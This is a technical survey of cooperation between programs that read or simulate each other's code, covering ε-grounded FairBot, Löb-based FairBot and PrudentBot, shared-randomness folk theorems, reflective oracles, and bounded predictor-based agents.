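The method works only if the two programs have exactly the same text. An extra space in one program makes both defect. So does rewording the rule in one of them as "if the programs differ, defect, and otherwise cooperate", although the rule is the same. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) consider giving the program a list of other programs to accept. They object that somebody would have to work out in advance which programs belong on the list, when the aim was a program that could work this out itself.

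### The copycat that never stops

A program that responds to its opponent's behavior instead of its text seems easy to write. It simulates how the opponent would play against it, then makes the same move. It therefore cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. It also gives the opponent a reason to cooperate.

A program that always simulates its opponent before choosing a move never produces a move against a copy of itself, because it starts an endless chain of simulations. If a run did finish, the simulated run inside it would have to finish in fewer steps. This is impossible because both runs carry out the same deterministic computation on the same input, and so must take the same number of steps.

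Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) fixes the copycat program by adding one line. The new program, called the *ε-grounded FairBot*, cooperates immediately with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program against its own and copies the opponent's move.

When two copies meet, each run in the chain stops with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise starts another. The chance that a chain has exactly $k$ runs is $(1-\varepsilon)^{k-1}\varepsilon$, so its expected length is

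$$\sum_{k\ge1} k\,(1-\varepsilon)^{k-1}\varepsilon \;=\; \frac1\varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, a chain averages 100 runs. The last run cooperates, and each earlier run copies the one after it, up to the real game. Both players therefore cooperate with certainty, however long the chains are.

A program that always defects does slightly better than the ε-grounded program when the two meet. The ε-grounded program cooperates with probability $\varepsilon$, so its expected payoff is $1-\varepsilon$ and the defector's is $1+3\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these are 0.99 and 1.03.

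To see whether any deviation pays, suppose that the opponent's program cooperates with probability $p$ against the ε-grounded program. The simulation gives it the same input as the real game but fresh random numbers, so the ε-grounded program cooperates with probability $\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)p$. The opponent expects

$$(1-p)+3\,[\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)p] \;=\; 1+3\varepsilon+(2-3\varepsilon)\,p .$$

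If $\varepsilon$ is below 2/3, the expected payoff rises with $p$ and reaches its maximum of 3 points when the player always cooperates. If $\varepsilon$ is above 2/3, always defecting earns more. Oesterheld's condition for two players with different values of $\varepsilon$ is that neither value exceeds 2/3 and at least one is positive. One of the two programs can therefore be the plain copycat, which has $\varepsilon = 0$.

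The opponent must face the same program in the simulation as in the real game. The online post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a shortcut meant to avoid a long chain of simulations. The program simulates the opponent playing against a simple program that always cooperates, and cooperates if the opponent does. But the opponent can read the code of the program it faces, so it can cooperate with the simple program and then defect in the real game.

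The ε-grounded program resembles tit for tat, with the deepest run as the first round and the real game as the last. Like tit for tat, it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 3 when it could have earned 4 by defecting.

### What happens without the coin

A deterministic player has to replace the coin flip with some rule. The next two cases illustrate what can go wrong, but they are not published results.

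**The same seed in every run.** We can describe a randomised program as a deterministic one that reads random bits from its input. With $\varepsilon = 1/8$, for example, it cooperates at once if the first three bits are zeros. Suppose that every nested run reads the same seed from the beginning. If the seed starts with 000, the first run cooperates and stops. Otherwise, the first run starts a second, which reads the same bits and starts a third, and the chain never ends. This happens with probability 7/8. Giving each player a separate seed doesn't help much, because the chain still ends only if at least one of the two seeds starts with 000, which has probability 15/64, or about 23%.

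Each run could instead drop the three bits it has used and pass on the rest. A seed that begins 010 110 000 then produces a chain of three runs. But if the opponent's program has the original seed, it can check whether any bits are missing. If none are, it is in the real game and can safely defect.

Suppose each program receives a number, its step budget, along with its opponent's code. Consider a program that cooperates when its budget is 0. At any higher budget $b$, it runs its opponent with budget $b-1$ and copies the result. The budget in the real game is 100. When two copies of this program play, each starts a chain of 101 runs, including its own, that ends in cooperation, so both cooperate.

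Suppose the opponent submits a program that defects when its budget is 100 and cooperates at every lower budget. The first player's program runs it with a budget of 99, gets "cooperate", and therefore cooperates. In the real game the opponent has a budget of 100 and defects, so it gets 4 and the first player gets 0. No program that relies only on running the opponent at lower budgets can deter this, because no run has a budget above 100 in which to respond to a defection at 100.

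The two cases fail for related reasons. A deterministic program always does the same thing on the same input, so the chain can end only if some run gets a different input from the first. But if the opponent can identify which input belongs to the first run, it can treat the real game as a special case. Random bits avoid both problems, because they differ from run to run and none of them marks the real game. The length of the chain therefore has to be unpredictable, but the move at the end can be certain. A pseudorandom sequence would also work, but its seed can't be written into the program, because the opponent reads the code.

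Limiting a simulation's actual running time causes a different problem. The post about the failed shortcut describes a program that simulates its opponent for one second, copies the answer, and defects if there is none. When two copies meet, the outermost simulation runs out of time before the ones nested inside it, so both defect. If the program instead cooperated when time ran out, an opponent could exploit it by waiting two seconds before defecting. The simulation would end before the defection, and the program would cooperate.

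Players can also toss their coins before the game and submit deterministic programs. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (February 2026), Oesterheld describes a hierarchy of such programs. Level 0 always cooperates, and each higher level cooperates if the opponent cooperates with the program one level below it. Any two programs from this hierarchy finish running when they play each other, because the levels fall with each simulation.

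Suppose a player picks level $k$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^k$. An opponent whose program defects against level 5 gains 1 point whenever it meets level 5. But level 6 runs the opponent against level 5, so it would defect in return and the opponent would lose 3 points. Level 6 is $1-\varepsilon$ times as likely as level 5, so defecting doesn't raise the opponent's expected score if $3(1-\varepsilon)\ge 1$, which again means $\varepsilon$ can be at most 2/3. As with the starting value in the hashing tournament, the choice of level has to stay secret until both players have submitted. Anyone who knew the level was 5 could submit a program that cooperates with level 4 and defects against level 5.

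### More players and shared randomness

With three players, the ε-grounded program may never halt. If it runs both opponents, each run starts $2(1-\varepsilon)$ new ones on average, which is more than one when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) solves this by making all the simulations stop together.

In the main version, every program receives the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.91, 0.04, the count is 3. The program first runs every program, including itself, on the sequence from 0.04 onwards, where the count is 0 and all of them act immediately. It then runs them on the sequence from 0.91 and from 0.35, and chooses its move based on all three results. The count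 falls with every level of simulation, so the process ends. A program can compute how many levels of simulation lie below it but not how many lie above, so it can't determine whether it is in the real game.

The programs repeat many of the same simulations. If at least two of the programs have $\varepsilon$ below 1/2, the expected running time is infinite, even though the programs finish with probability 1. Storing and reusing the result of each simulation reduces the expected time to a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

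The programs in effect play a repeated game in simulation, with access to the whole history. Cooper and colleagues use this to prove a folk theorem. Any payoffs the players can reach, with or without coordinating their random choices, are the payoffs of some program equilibrium of this kind, provided each player gets strictly more than the others could hold it to. Simulation with shared randomness can therefore do almost everything that comparing code can, without depending on how the programs are written.

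Without shared randomness, each program has to run its simulations on private random numbers, and the theorem fails. In the paper's example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. If several defect, the first two in numerical order get 14 each. The others can stop a defector only if both hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9.

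If the pirates share their random numbers, the other two programs find the same simulated defection and both hire lawyers, so defecting brings pirate 1 only 9. Without shared numbers, pirate 1 can use its private sequence to defect with probability 3/4, in such a way that each of the other programs detects this with probability at most 3/4. The two detections are independent of each other and of what pirate 1 really does. Both lawyers then turn up only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 expects

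$$\tfrac34\left(\tfrac{9}{16}\cdot 9+\tfrac{7}{16}\cdot 14\right)+\tfrac14\left(\tfrac{9}{16}\cdot 9+\tfrac{7}{16}\cdot 10\right)=10.75 .$$

If the others respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 still expects about 10.66. Both figures are above the 10 it gets by cooperating.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, no programs that use each other's code only by running it can keep all three pirates cooperating. The proof assumes a mild condition that stops programs from refusing to halt as a punishment. The folk theorem does hold without shared randomness if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

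Some equilibria need more than one simulation of the same opponent. Suppose that player 1 has \$3 and can send it to player 2, which doubles it to \$6. Player 2 then either returns \$4 or keeps everything. Let player 2's program keep everything with probability $g$. If player 1's program simulates it once and sends the money after a fair result, player 2 expects $(1-g)(2+4g)$. This is 2 for a program that is always fair but 2.25 when $g$ is 1/4, so some greed pays. If player 1's program simulates it twice, with independent random numbers, and requires both results to be fair, player 2 expects

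$$(1-g)^2(2+4g)=2-6g^2+4g^3,$$

which is never more than 2. Alice had no such protection against a robot with unpredictable randomness, because she trusted it whenever the odds favored her. Player 1's program is a commitment to a stricter rule.

The players need the same source of shared randomness and, for the exact match with a repeated game, the same $\varepsilon$. Oesterheld told Filan that the programs still halt if the values differ slightly, but that it becomes harder to say what they will do. The scheme also has to discourage private randomness. If a simulated program reads its private numbers, the others learn only that it did so, and the strategies behind the folk theorem punish this. This is a problem for a player who needs to choose a password, since everybody can predict a password drawn from the shared numbers. Oesterheld answers that the equilibrium could also punish any other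 player who used that password.

### Simulating the game together

The players can also use a shared device to run the simulation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a device that simulates the whole interaction, including the device itself, and shows the result to both players before they move. Each time it is used, there is a small probability, say 1%, that it runs no simulation and the players must act without one. Only the moves in the real game affect the players' payoffs.

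The result is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, meaning that any given strategies earn the same expected payoffs in both. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real game to the last. If the device simulates with probability $p$, the chance of exactly $k$ simulations below the real game is $p^k(1-p)$. In a repeated game where each round counts $p$ times as much as the one before, round $k+1$ has this same share of the total weight. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore applies directly, for any number of players.

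Consider two players who cooperate unless they have seen a defection in a simulation. A player who is about to move has a probability of $1-p$ of being in the real game, however many simulations it has seen, and defecting there would gain it 1. Otherwise it is in a simulation, where defecting would lead both real players to defect and lower its payoff from 3 to 1. Cooperation is stable if $1-p \le 2p$, so the device may refuse up to 2/3 of the time, the same limit as for the ε-grounded program.

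The recursion is essential. If the device ran only one simulation, in which the players had no device of their own, anyone who saw a simulation would know they were in the real game and would defect. A fixed limit on the number of simulations causes the same problem as the step budget. Kovařík and colleagues show that such a limit makes the game equivalent to a finitely repeated one. If the device always runs exactly three simulations, all the weight falls on the fourth round and the device makes no difference. If it runs each of the three with probability 0.8, the four rounds have weights of 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512. This doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma either, because players who have seen three simulations know they are in the real game.

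The players must also be unable to tell a simulation from reality. This is easy when they are programs that receive very little information. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob each authorise Cecile to donate up to \$100,000 on their behalf, and their programs receive only a list of the amounts chosen in the simulations below them. If the programs had to make the payments from their owners' online accounts, Cecile would need a convincing replica of the banks' systems.

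### Cooperation by proof

A deterministic program can avoid the endless chain without random numbers by proving what its opponent will do instead of running it. Barasz and colleagues study a program called *FairBot*. It searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and otherwise defects. The proofs use *Peano arithmetic*, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs.

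Two FairBots cooperate, although this looks as circular as the copycat. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this with a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s. *Löb's theorem* is that if the axioms prove $\Box S\to S$, where $\Box S$ is the statement that $S$ has a proof, then they prove $S$ itself. This is a strong conclusion, because $\Box S\to S$ means only that $S$ is true if it has a proof. The axioms prove this only about statements that they can prove anyway, although one might expect them to prove it about every statement.

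Let $A$ be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and $B$ the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The second program cooperates if it finds a proof of $A$, so $\Box A\to B$. Anyone can verify this from its code.
2. In the same way, $\Box B\to A$.
3. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" contains a proof of each. By the first two steps, both statements are then true, so $\Box(A\text{ and }B)\to (A\text{ and }B)$.
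4. By Löb's theorem, "$A$ and $B$" has a proof.
5. Each program's search therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

The theorem follows from a self-referring sentence. Suppose the axioms prove $\Box S\to S$. Logicians can construct a sentence $L$ equivalent to "if $L$ has a proof, then $S$ is true", or $\Box L\to S$.

1. Suppose that $L$ has a proof. Then $\Box L\to S$ has one too. Since a proof can be checked mechanically, the statement $\Box L$ also has a proof. Together these give a proof of $S$, so $\Box L\to\Box S$.
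2. By assumption $\Box S\to S$, so $\Box L\to S$.
3. But this is what $L$ asserts, so the argument so far is a proof of $L$.
4. Since $L$ has a proof, $\Box L$ is true and provable, and $S$ follows from step 2.

No step runs either program. The argument uses only the rule in each program's code, which is how it avoids the endless chain.

The online post *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* reverses FairBot to get a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. Although this program cooperates by default, two such programs defect against each other, by the same argument with cooperation and defection exchanged. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both self-consistent, and the outcome depends on whether the programs look for a proof of cooperation or of defection.

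No program can decide for every statement whether it has a proof, so FairBot as described can't be implemented. A real version has to stop searching at some proof length, such as a million characters. It always halts, whatever its opponent does, and it defects if the limit is too short for the proof. In 2019 Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which shows that two limited FairBots still cooperate if both limits are long enough, even if the limits differ.

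FairBot never cooperates with a defector as long as its axioms prove only true statements, but like the ε-grounded program, it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues construct a stricter program, *PrudentBot*, which also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This second proof needs stronger axioms. Proving that FairBot defects against a constant defector requires ruling out that FairBot finds a false proof that the defector cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't rule this out because it can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds that consistency as an axiom.

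The table shows how each program acts against four opponents.

| Program | An exact copy | A rewritten copy | One that always cooperates | One that always defects | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code comparison | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects | No |
| Plain copycat | Never halts | Never halts | Cooperates | Defects | No |
| ε-grounded | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects with probability $1-\varepsilon$ | Yes |
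| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | No |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | No |

Players who choose different methods can still cooperate. Oesterheld proves that FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded program. If FairBot can prove that the ε-grounded program cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and the ε-grounded program is then certain to cooperate too, because it either does so at once or copies FairBot. It follows by Löb's theorem that both cooperate. PrudentBot also cooperates if it accepts opponents that defect against a constant defector with probability $1-\varepsilon$ instead of always. A program that compares code, however, defects against all the others.

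### What proof and simulation require

For a deterministic player that can't compute anything unpredictable to its opponent, proof seems better than simulation, because knowing in advance what FairBot will do doesn't help an opponent exploit it. The main difficulty is finding the proof. There are more than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ strings of a million characters, so a program can't try them all. For programs that act only on what they can prove about each other, a special method finds the outcome in polynomial time. But if the opponent is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its output. Simulation still works in that case, as long as someone can run the network.

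Simulation takes longer as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, two ε-grounded programs need 1,000 runs on average to reach a result that was certain from the start. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a program could recognise this pattern in the code and skip the runs. That would be a limited form of proof and would work only for opponents whose code shows the pattern clearly.

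Oesterheld also listed several open problems in the interview. Researchers haven't fully described the equilibria that simulation can reach without shared randomness. He expects that proof-based programs with shared randomness could achieve a full folk theorem, but nobody has published a proof. Researchers call a program equilibrium robust if small changes to the code don't destroy it, but they haven't agreed on a formal solution concept that captures this.

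Oesterheld has mixed feelings about the folk theorems. They allow nearly every outcome that is better for each player than the worst punishment, including very bad outcomes. Having more equilibria also makes it harder for players to settle on the same one. In practice, players would rarely see each other's full code. Oesterheld thinks this could be an advantage, since players who know less about each other may have fewer equilibria to choose from.

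Another open question is what a program should do if it makes its own decisions. In a program game, the rational player is the person who submits the code. FairBot doesn't compare payoffs, and the program that compares code would follow its rule even if cooperating became harmful. Oesterheld considers it unsettled how the best program to submit relates to the best choice for an agent that others are simulating.

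## Equilibrium among bounded agents that model one another

Unlike FairBot, an agent that makes its own decisions has to estimate what each action will earn. This depends on what the other agents will do, and they are estimating what it will do. In matching pennies, two such agents can't both predict the other's exact move and act on that prediction. A theory in which agents model each other must therefore leave something unpredictable, and three theories do this in different ways.

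### A shared oracle that answers at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, suppose that all players can consult a *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. A query consists of a program $M$, which outputs 0 or 1, and a fraction $p$. It asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$. The answer $O(M,p)$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and it must satisfy

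$$\Pr[M=1]>p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=1,\qquad \Pr[M=1]<p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=0 .$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. Calls are independent, so a program that repeats the question may get a different answer.

The oracle avoids the diagonal argument by randomizing some of its answers. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes and the program would always output 0. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no and the program would always output 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 1/2, so the oracle must answer yes half the time. An oracle with fixed answers can't do this. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that machines with a halting oracle for ordinary programs can predict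 those programs but, in general, can't predict each other.

Matching pennies works the same way. The matcher does better with heads if the mismatcher plays heads more than half the time, so it asks the oracle whether this is true and plays heads if the answer is yes. The mismatcher asks the same question about the matcher and plays tails if the answer is yes. If the mismatcher played heads more than half the time, the matcher would always play heads, so the mismatcher would always play tails, a contradiction. Assuming that the mismatcher plays heads less than half the time leads to a contradiction too. Both must therefore play heads exactly half the time. Neither program tosses a coin, because each plays the oracle's random answer.

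For any other game with two actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, a player can write an auxiliary program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2},$$

where $u(1)$ and $u(0)$ are its expected payoffs from the two actions. This is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the player asks the oracle about the auxiliary program and plays the answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose this way are in a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their queries correctly. Conversely, for every equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, there is a reflective oracle that makes the players play it. Chicken has three equilibria, so different oracles can make the first driver swerve, make the second driver swerve, or make each go straight one time in ten.

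Equilibria can also be used to construct oracles, at least for a finite set of questions about programs that consult the oracle a limited number of times. For the program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, the game has three players. The main player's probability of choosing 1 is the oracle's probability of saying yes. Choosing 0 gives the main player a payoff of 1/2, and choosing 1 should give a payoff equal to the probability that the program outputs 1. That probability depends on how often the main player chooses 1, so the game adds a second player to copy the main player's probabilities. The main player then gets a payoff of 1 for choosing 1 if the copy chooses 0. A third player bets on the direction in which the copy's choice differs from the main player's, and the copy wins by matching the bet. If the copy chooses 1 more often than the main player, the third player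 bets on 0, which gives the copy a reason to choose 0 more often. In equilibrium, the main player and the copy both choose 1 with probability 1/2.

The oracle reveals probabilities, so players can in effect simulate mixed strategies. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) stresses that reflective oracles change the model of computation, and that ordinary randomisation doesn't let a player predict every opponent's exact next move.

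### Evidence from one's own choice

These players evaluate an action by its effects while holding the others' behaviour fixed, so they defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even against an exact copy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that instead predict their own actions along with everything else, and treat their own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose.

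Suppose such an agent believes that its opponent will make the same choice it does with probability $m$. With Nachbar's payoffs, it expects $4m$ from cooperating and $m+6(1-m)$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $m$ is above 2/3. Meulemans and colleagues define new equilibrium concepts for these agents, called *embedded equilibria*. They prove that the agents converge to an approximate version in which each plays a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices are correlated with the others'. The proof assumes that each agent's initial beliefs give nonzero probability to what actually happens. A shared oracle therefore does not by itself lead to Nash equilibrium, because the outcome also depends on how the agents evaluate their options.

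### Learning with a shared oracle

A player that doesn't know which program it faces has to consider many programs, some of which may never stop. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses a definition of reflective oracles that covers such programs. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle answers as if the program outputs 1 with some fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5. A player can find this probability by asking the oracle whether it is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer, and so on. Ten questions locate it to within 1/1024. The player never runs the program, so there is no endless chain of simulations.

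With a reflective oracle, a predictor can also dominate the class it belongs to, which no predictor limited to $O(f(n))$ time could do. Kusum describes a predictor $\xi$, itself a program that uses the oracle, such that

$$\xi(\sigma)\;\ge\;2^{-\ell}\,\nu(\sigma)$$

for every finite sequence of moves $\sigma$ and every rival hypothesis $\nu$ that uses the same oracle and has a description of $\ell$ bits.

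Suppose a rival asks the oracle which move has the higher probability under $\xi$, and then plays the other one. Whenever $\xi$'s forecast differs from 1/2, the rival's move is certain although $\xi$ gave it a probability below 1/2, so the ratio of $\nu(\sigma)$ to $\xi(\sigma)$ more than doubles. But the inequality allows the ratio to double at most $\ell$ times. When the forecast is exactly 1/2, the oracle can randomise, and the logarithm of the ratio does not fall on average. Against a rival with a 100-bit description, $\xi$'s forecast therefore differs from 1/2 in fewer than 100 rounds on average, and is exactly 1/2 in all the others.

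Kusum also shows that $\xi$ can exploit an opponent that is only partly predictable. Suppose the opponent repeats its previous move in every even round, while its moves in odd rounds follow no computable rule. One hypothesis predicts the repetition in even rounds and uses $\xi$'s forecasts in odd rounds. It uses only the oracle, so it belongs to the class that $\xi$ dominates. The two forecasts agree in odd rounds, so $\xi$ can predict worse than this hypothesis only in even ones. If the hypothesis has a 100-bit description, $\xi$ gives the correct move a probability of 1/2 or less in at most 100 even rounds. A matcher that follows $\xi$ therefore wins nearly all the even rounds in the long run. Standard Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that weights hypotheses by the length of their programs, can fail to learn this pattern.

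*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to players who learn about each other. Its strategy class contains every strategy that a program with the oracle can play, including every computable strategy and a best response to any reasonable belief about which strategies in the class the other players are using. If players with such beliefs repeat a known game forever, their play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

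Nachbar's impossibility theorem doesn't apply because the class violates one of its conditions. Wyeth and colleagues state this condition as requiring that for every randomised strategy in the class there is a deterministic one whose every move has at least some minimum probability under the randomised strategy. They construct a strategy that has no such counterpart. In round $t$ it queries the oracle for what the $t$-th program on a list would do, and does the opposite. So a deterministic player that is program number 50 makes a move in round 50 that this strategy would never make.

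Wyeth and colleagues also give two replies to Foster and Young, whose players almost never have a reason to randomise because small random changes in the payoffs prevent exact ties. First, payoffs in Wyeth and colleagues' model can't vary by arbitrary real numbers, since the model has only countably many games and strategies. Second, the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value, as with $\xi$'s forecasts of exactly 1/2. The first reply restricts the problem, so it doesn't show that Foster and Young were wrong about the games they studied.

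No program can act as a reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of approximations that converges to the right values, though there is no way to tell how close the current one is. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein proved this in 2016 for two possible outputs, and Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to any finite number. They also show that players who don't know the game can converge to approximate best responses using limit-computable strategies. Their strategy is *Thompson sampling*, in which a player repeatedly picks a theory of its situation at random, weighted by each theory's current plausibility, and acts on it for a while. Limit-computability brings reflective oracles closer to what real computers can do, but a player with a deadline may have to move before its approximation is accurate enough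 to be useful.

The assumption that all the players use the same oracle is harder to justify. In Chicken, two drivers with different oracles could crash because each oracle selects the equilibrium in which its own driver goes straight. Wyeth and colleagues concede that the assumption is critical and difficult to defend. They tentatively suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

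### The best prediction that resources allow

The theory of *optimal predictor systems* replaces the oracle with prediction programs that have limited time. It considers games whose payoffs depend on a randomly drawn problem $x$, such as a large number that is hard to factor. For each of its actions, an agent needs to estimate a payoff $f(x)$ that it may be unable to calculate. A predictor $P$ is optimal if every rival predictor $Q$ that runs in polynomial time satisfies

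$$E\big[(P(x)-f(x))^2\big]\;\le\;E\big[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\big]+\delta,$$

where $\delta$ shrinks as the problems get larger and the predictors get more time.

An action's payoff depends on what the other agents do, and they act on their own predictions. An optimal predictor system is a set of predictors, each of which is optimal given the others. Each predictor may use random bits and receives a short hint, called *advice*, whose length grows only logarithmically. Suitable advice provably exists, but the theory gives no practical way to find it.

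Suppose an agent always takes the action with the highest predicted payoff. This *strict maximiser* does nearly as well as any alternative rule with somewhat less computing time, for the following reasons:

1. An optimal predictor can't be too high, on average, in a large set of cases that a fast program can recognise. If it were too high by 0.1 in a tenth of all cases, subtracting 0.1 in those cases would reduce the mean squared error by 0.001.
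2. The cases in which a fast rule chooses a given action form such a set. So the average payoff that the predictor expects from the rule's choices is close to what they really earn. The same holds for the maximiser's own choices.
3. In every case, the maximiser's choice has at least as high a predicted payoff as the rule's choice. Its real average payoff is therefore at least as high, except for a small error.

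If every player is a strict maximiser, none can gain more than a small amount by switching to such a rule. This is a bounded version of an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, each player could expect a payoff of 1/2 by tossing a coin, so each player's current expected payoff is at most slightly below 1/2. The payoffs add up to 1, so both are close to 1/2.

Strict maximisers' moves vary even though the agents don't set out to mix. The variation arises because the predictors use random bits, the agents break ties at random, and each agent draws its predictor's computing time at random from a very wide range. The random time limit also contributes to the error, since an agent sometimes draws less time than a rival rule would use. If one player's moves follow a pattern simple enough for the other to detect, the other's predictor takes it into account.

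A second kind of agent, the *thermaliser*, chooses each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its predicted payoff. If $u(a)$ is the predicted payoff of action $a$, the probability is proportional to $2^{u(a)/T}$, where the temperature $T$ determines how random the choice is. In a choice between two actions with $T=0.1$, the better action is twice as likely as the other if its predicted payoff is 0.1 higher, and has a probability of about 52% if its predicted payoff is 0.01 higher. A strict maximiser would always take the better action in both cases.

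Thermalisers approximately maximise their expected payoff plus $T$ times the entropy of their choice. They are therefore in equilibrium with respect to this sum, and may give up some payoff to be random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with Nachbar's payoffs divided by 6 so that they lie between 0 and 1, two thermalisers with $T=0.1$ each cooperate 20% of the time. At $T=0.05$, they cooperate about 8% of the time. Using thermalisers also allows the advice to be a fixed string, because a small change in a prediction changes their behaviour only slightly, whereas the general construction needs random advice.

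The bounded equilibrium result applies when the number of actions stays fixed as computing time grows. It doesn't provide a fast way to find equilibria in games with very many actions, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works for all such games.

### Experiments on one's own decision

Strict maximisers and thermalisers estimate an action's payoff by putting that action into the payoff function and leaving the other players' behaviour unchanged. An agent could instead ask what it should expect to earn given that its own program chooses action $a$, which is a ratio:

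$$\frac{E[\text{payoff, counted only when the program chooses } a]}{\Pr[\text{the program chooses } a]}.$$

If the agent's predictor can predict that the program won't choose $a$, the numerator and denominator are both zero and the ratio is undefined. If they are only close to zero, a small error in either can change the estimate greatly.

One remedy is for the agent to pseudorandomise its action. It usually takes the action it thinks best, but occasionally takes another, following a rule that its own predictor can't foresee. If this gives every action a probability of at least 1%, an error of 0.0001 in the ratio's numerator changes the estimate by at most 0.01. The agent only has to be unpredictable to the predictor it uses for its own decision, not to its opponent. It can achieve this, for example, by giving that predictor less time than the final choice takes.

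What agents learn depends on how their experiments are related. If two copies of an agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma and follow the same pseudorandom rule on the same input, they always make the same choice. Each will find that it gets 4 when it cooperates and 1 when it defects. If they experiment independently, each will find that defecting earns more whatever the other does.

### Agents that test promises

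The agents of Oesterheld and colleagues, called *boundedly rational inductive agents*, estimate payoffs only for the options they choose. In round $t$ the agent chooses an option, estimates that it will earn $e_t$, and then receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis again recommends an option and promises a reward, written $h_t$. The agent has to meet two conditions, the second of which makes the requirement to test hypotheses exact:

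- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the average of $e_t-r_t$ must not stay above zero.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than $e_t$ in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have a set of tests $M$, which are rounds in which it chose what the hypothesis recommended. In the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis, the total of $r_t-h_t$ over the tests so far must tend to minus infinity.

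An agent can meet the condition on overestimation by always estimating 0, whatever it chooses, and the coverage condition by always estimating 1, because no hypothesis can promise more. To meet both, it has to test the hypotheses that promise more than it is earning and follow those whose recommendations earn the promised amount.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its balance if that is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises more than it delivers therefore loses money until it can no longer win.

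New hypotheses need money to start bidding, so each receives a small allowance. In the paper's example, hypothesis number $i$ receives $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$. The allowances over a million rounds add up to less than 24. Total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, so over those rounds the agent overestimates by less than 0.000024 per round on average. Yet each hypothesis eventually receives an unlimited amount, so the agent can't ignore it forever. The agent needs to run only finitely many hypotheses in any round, but that number has to keep growing, so the agent takes slightly more time than the hypotheses it covers.

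Learning can be extremely slow. Suppose the first hypothesis keeps its promise of 0.5, the tenth would earn 0.9, and no other does better than the first. If the tenth receives its allowance from round 11 on, it needs about $5\times10^{22}$ rounds to save the 0.5 it must bid to win. An allowance of $1/(\sqrt n\,i^2)$ also meets the requirements of the proof and shortens the wait to about 800 rounds, but it lets the agent overestimate more in the meantime. The two conditions concern only the limit, so they don't restrict how long learning can take.

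The agents also value pseudorandom options correctly. Suppose an option's payoffs average 1/2 and are random in the von Mises-Wald-Church sense to anyone with the agent's computing time. One hypothesis always recommends this option and promises 0.49. If the agent rejected this hypothesis infinitely often, it would need an infinite set of tests in which the option's payoffs averaged less than 0.49. But the agent would have chosen those tests within its own time limit, so the payoffs in them must average 1/2. The agent's own payoff must therefore average at least 1/2 per round in the long run.

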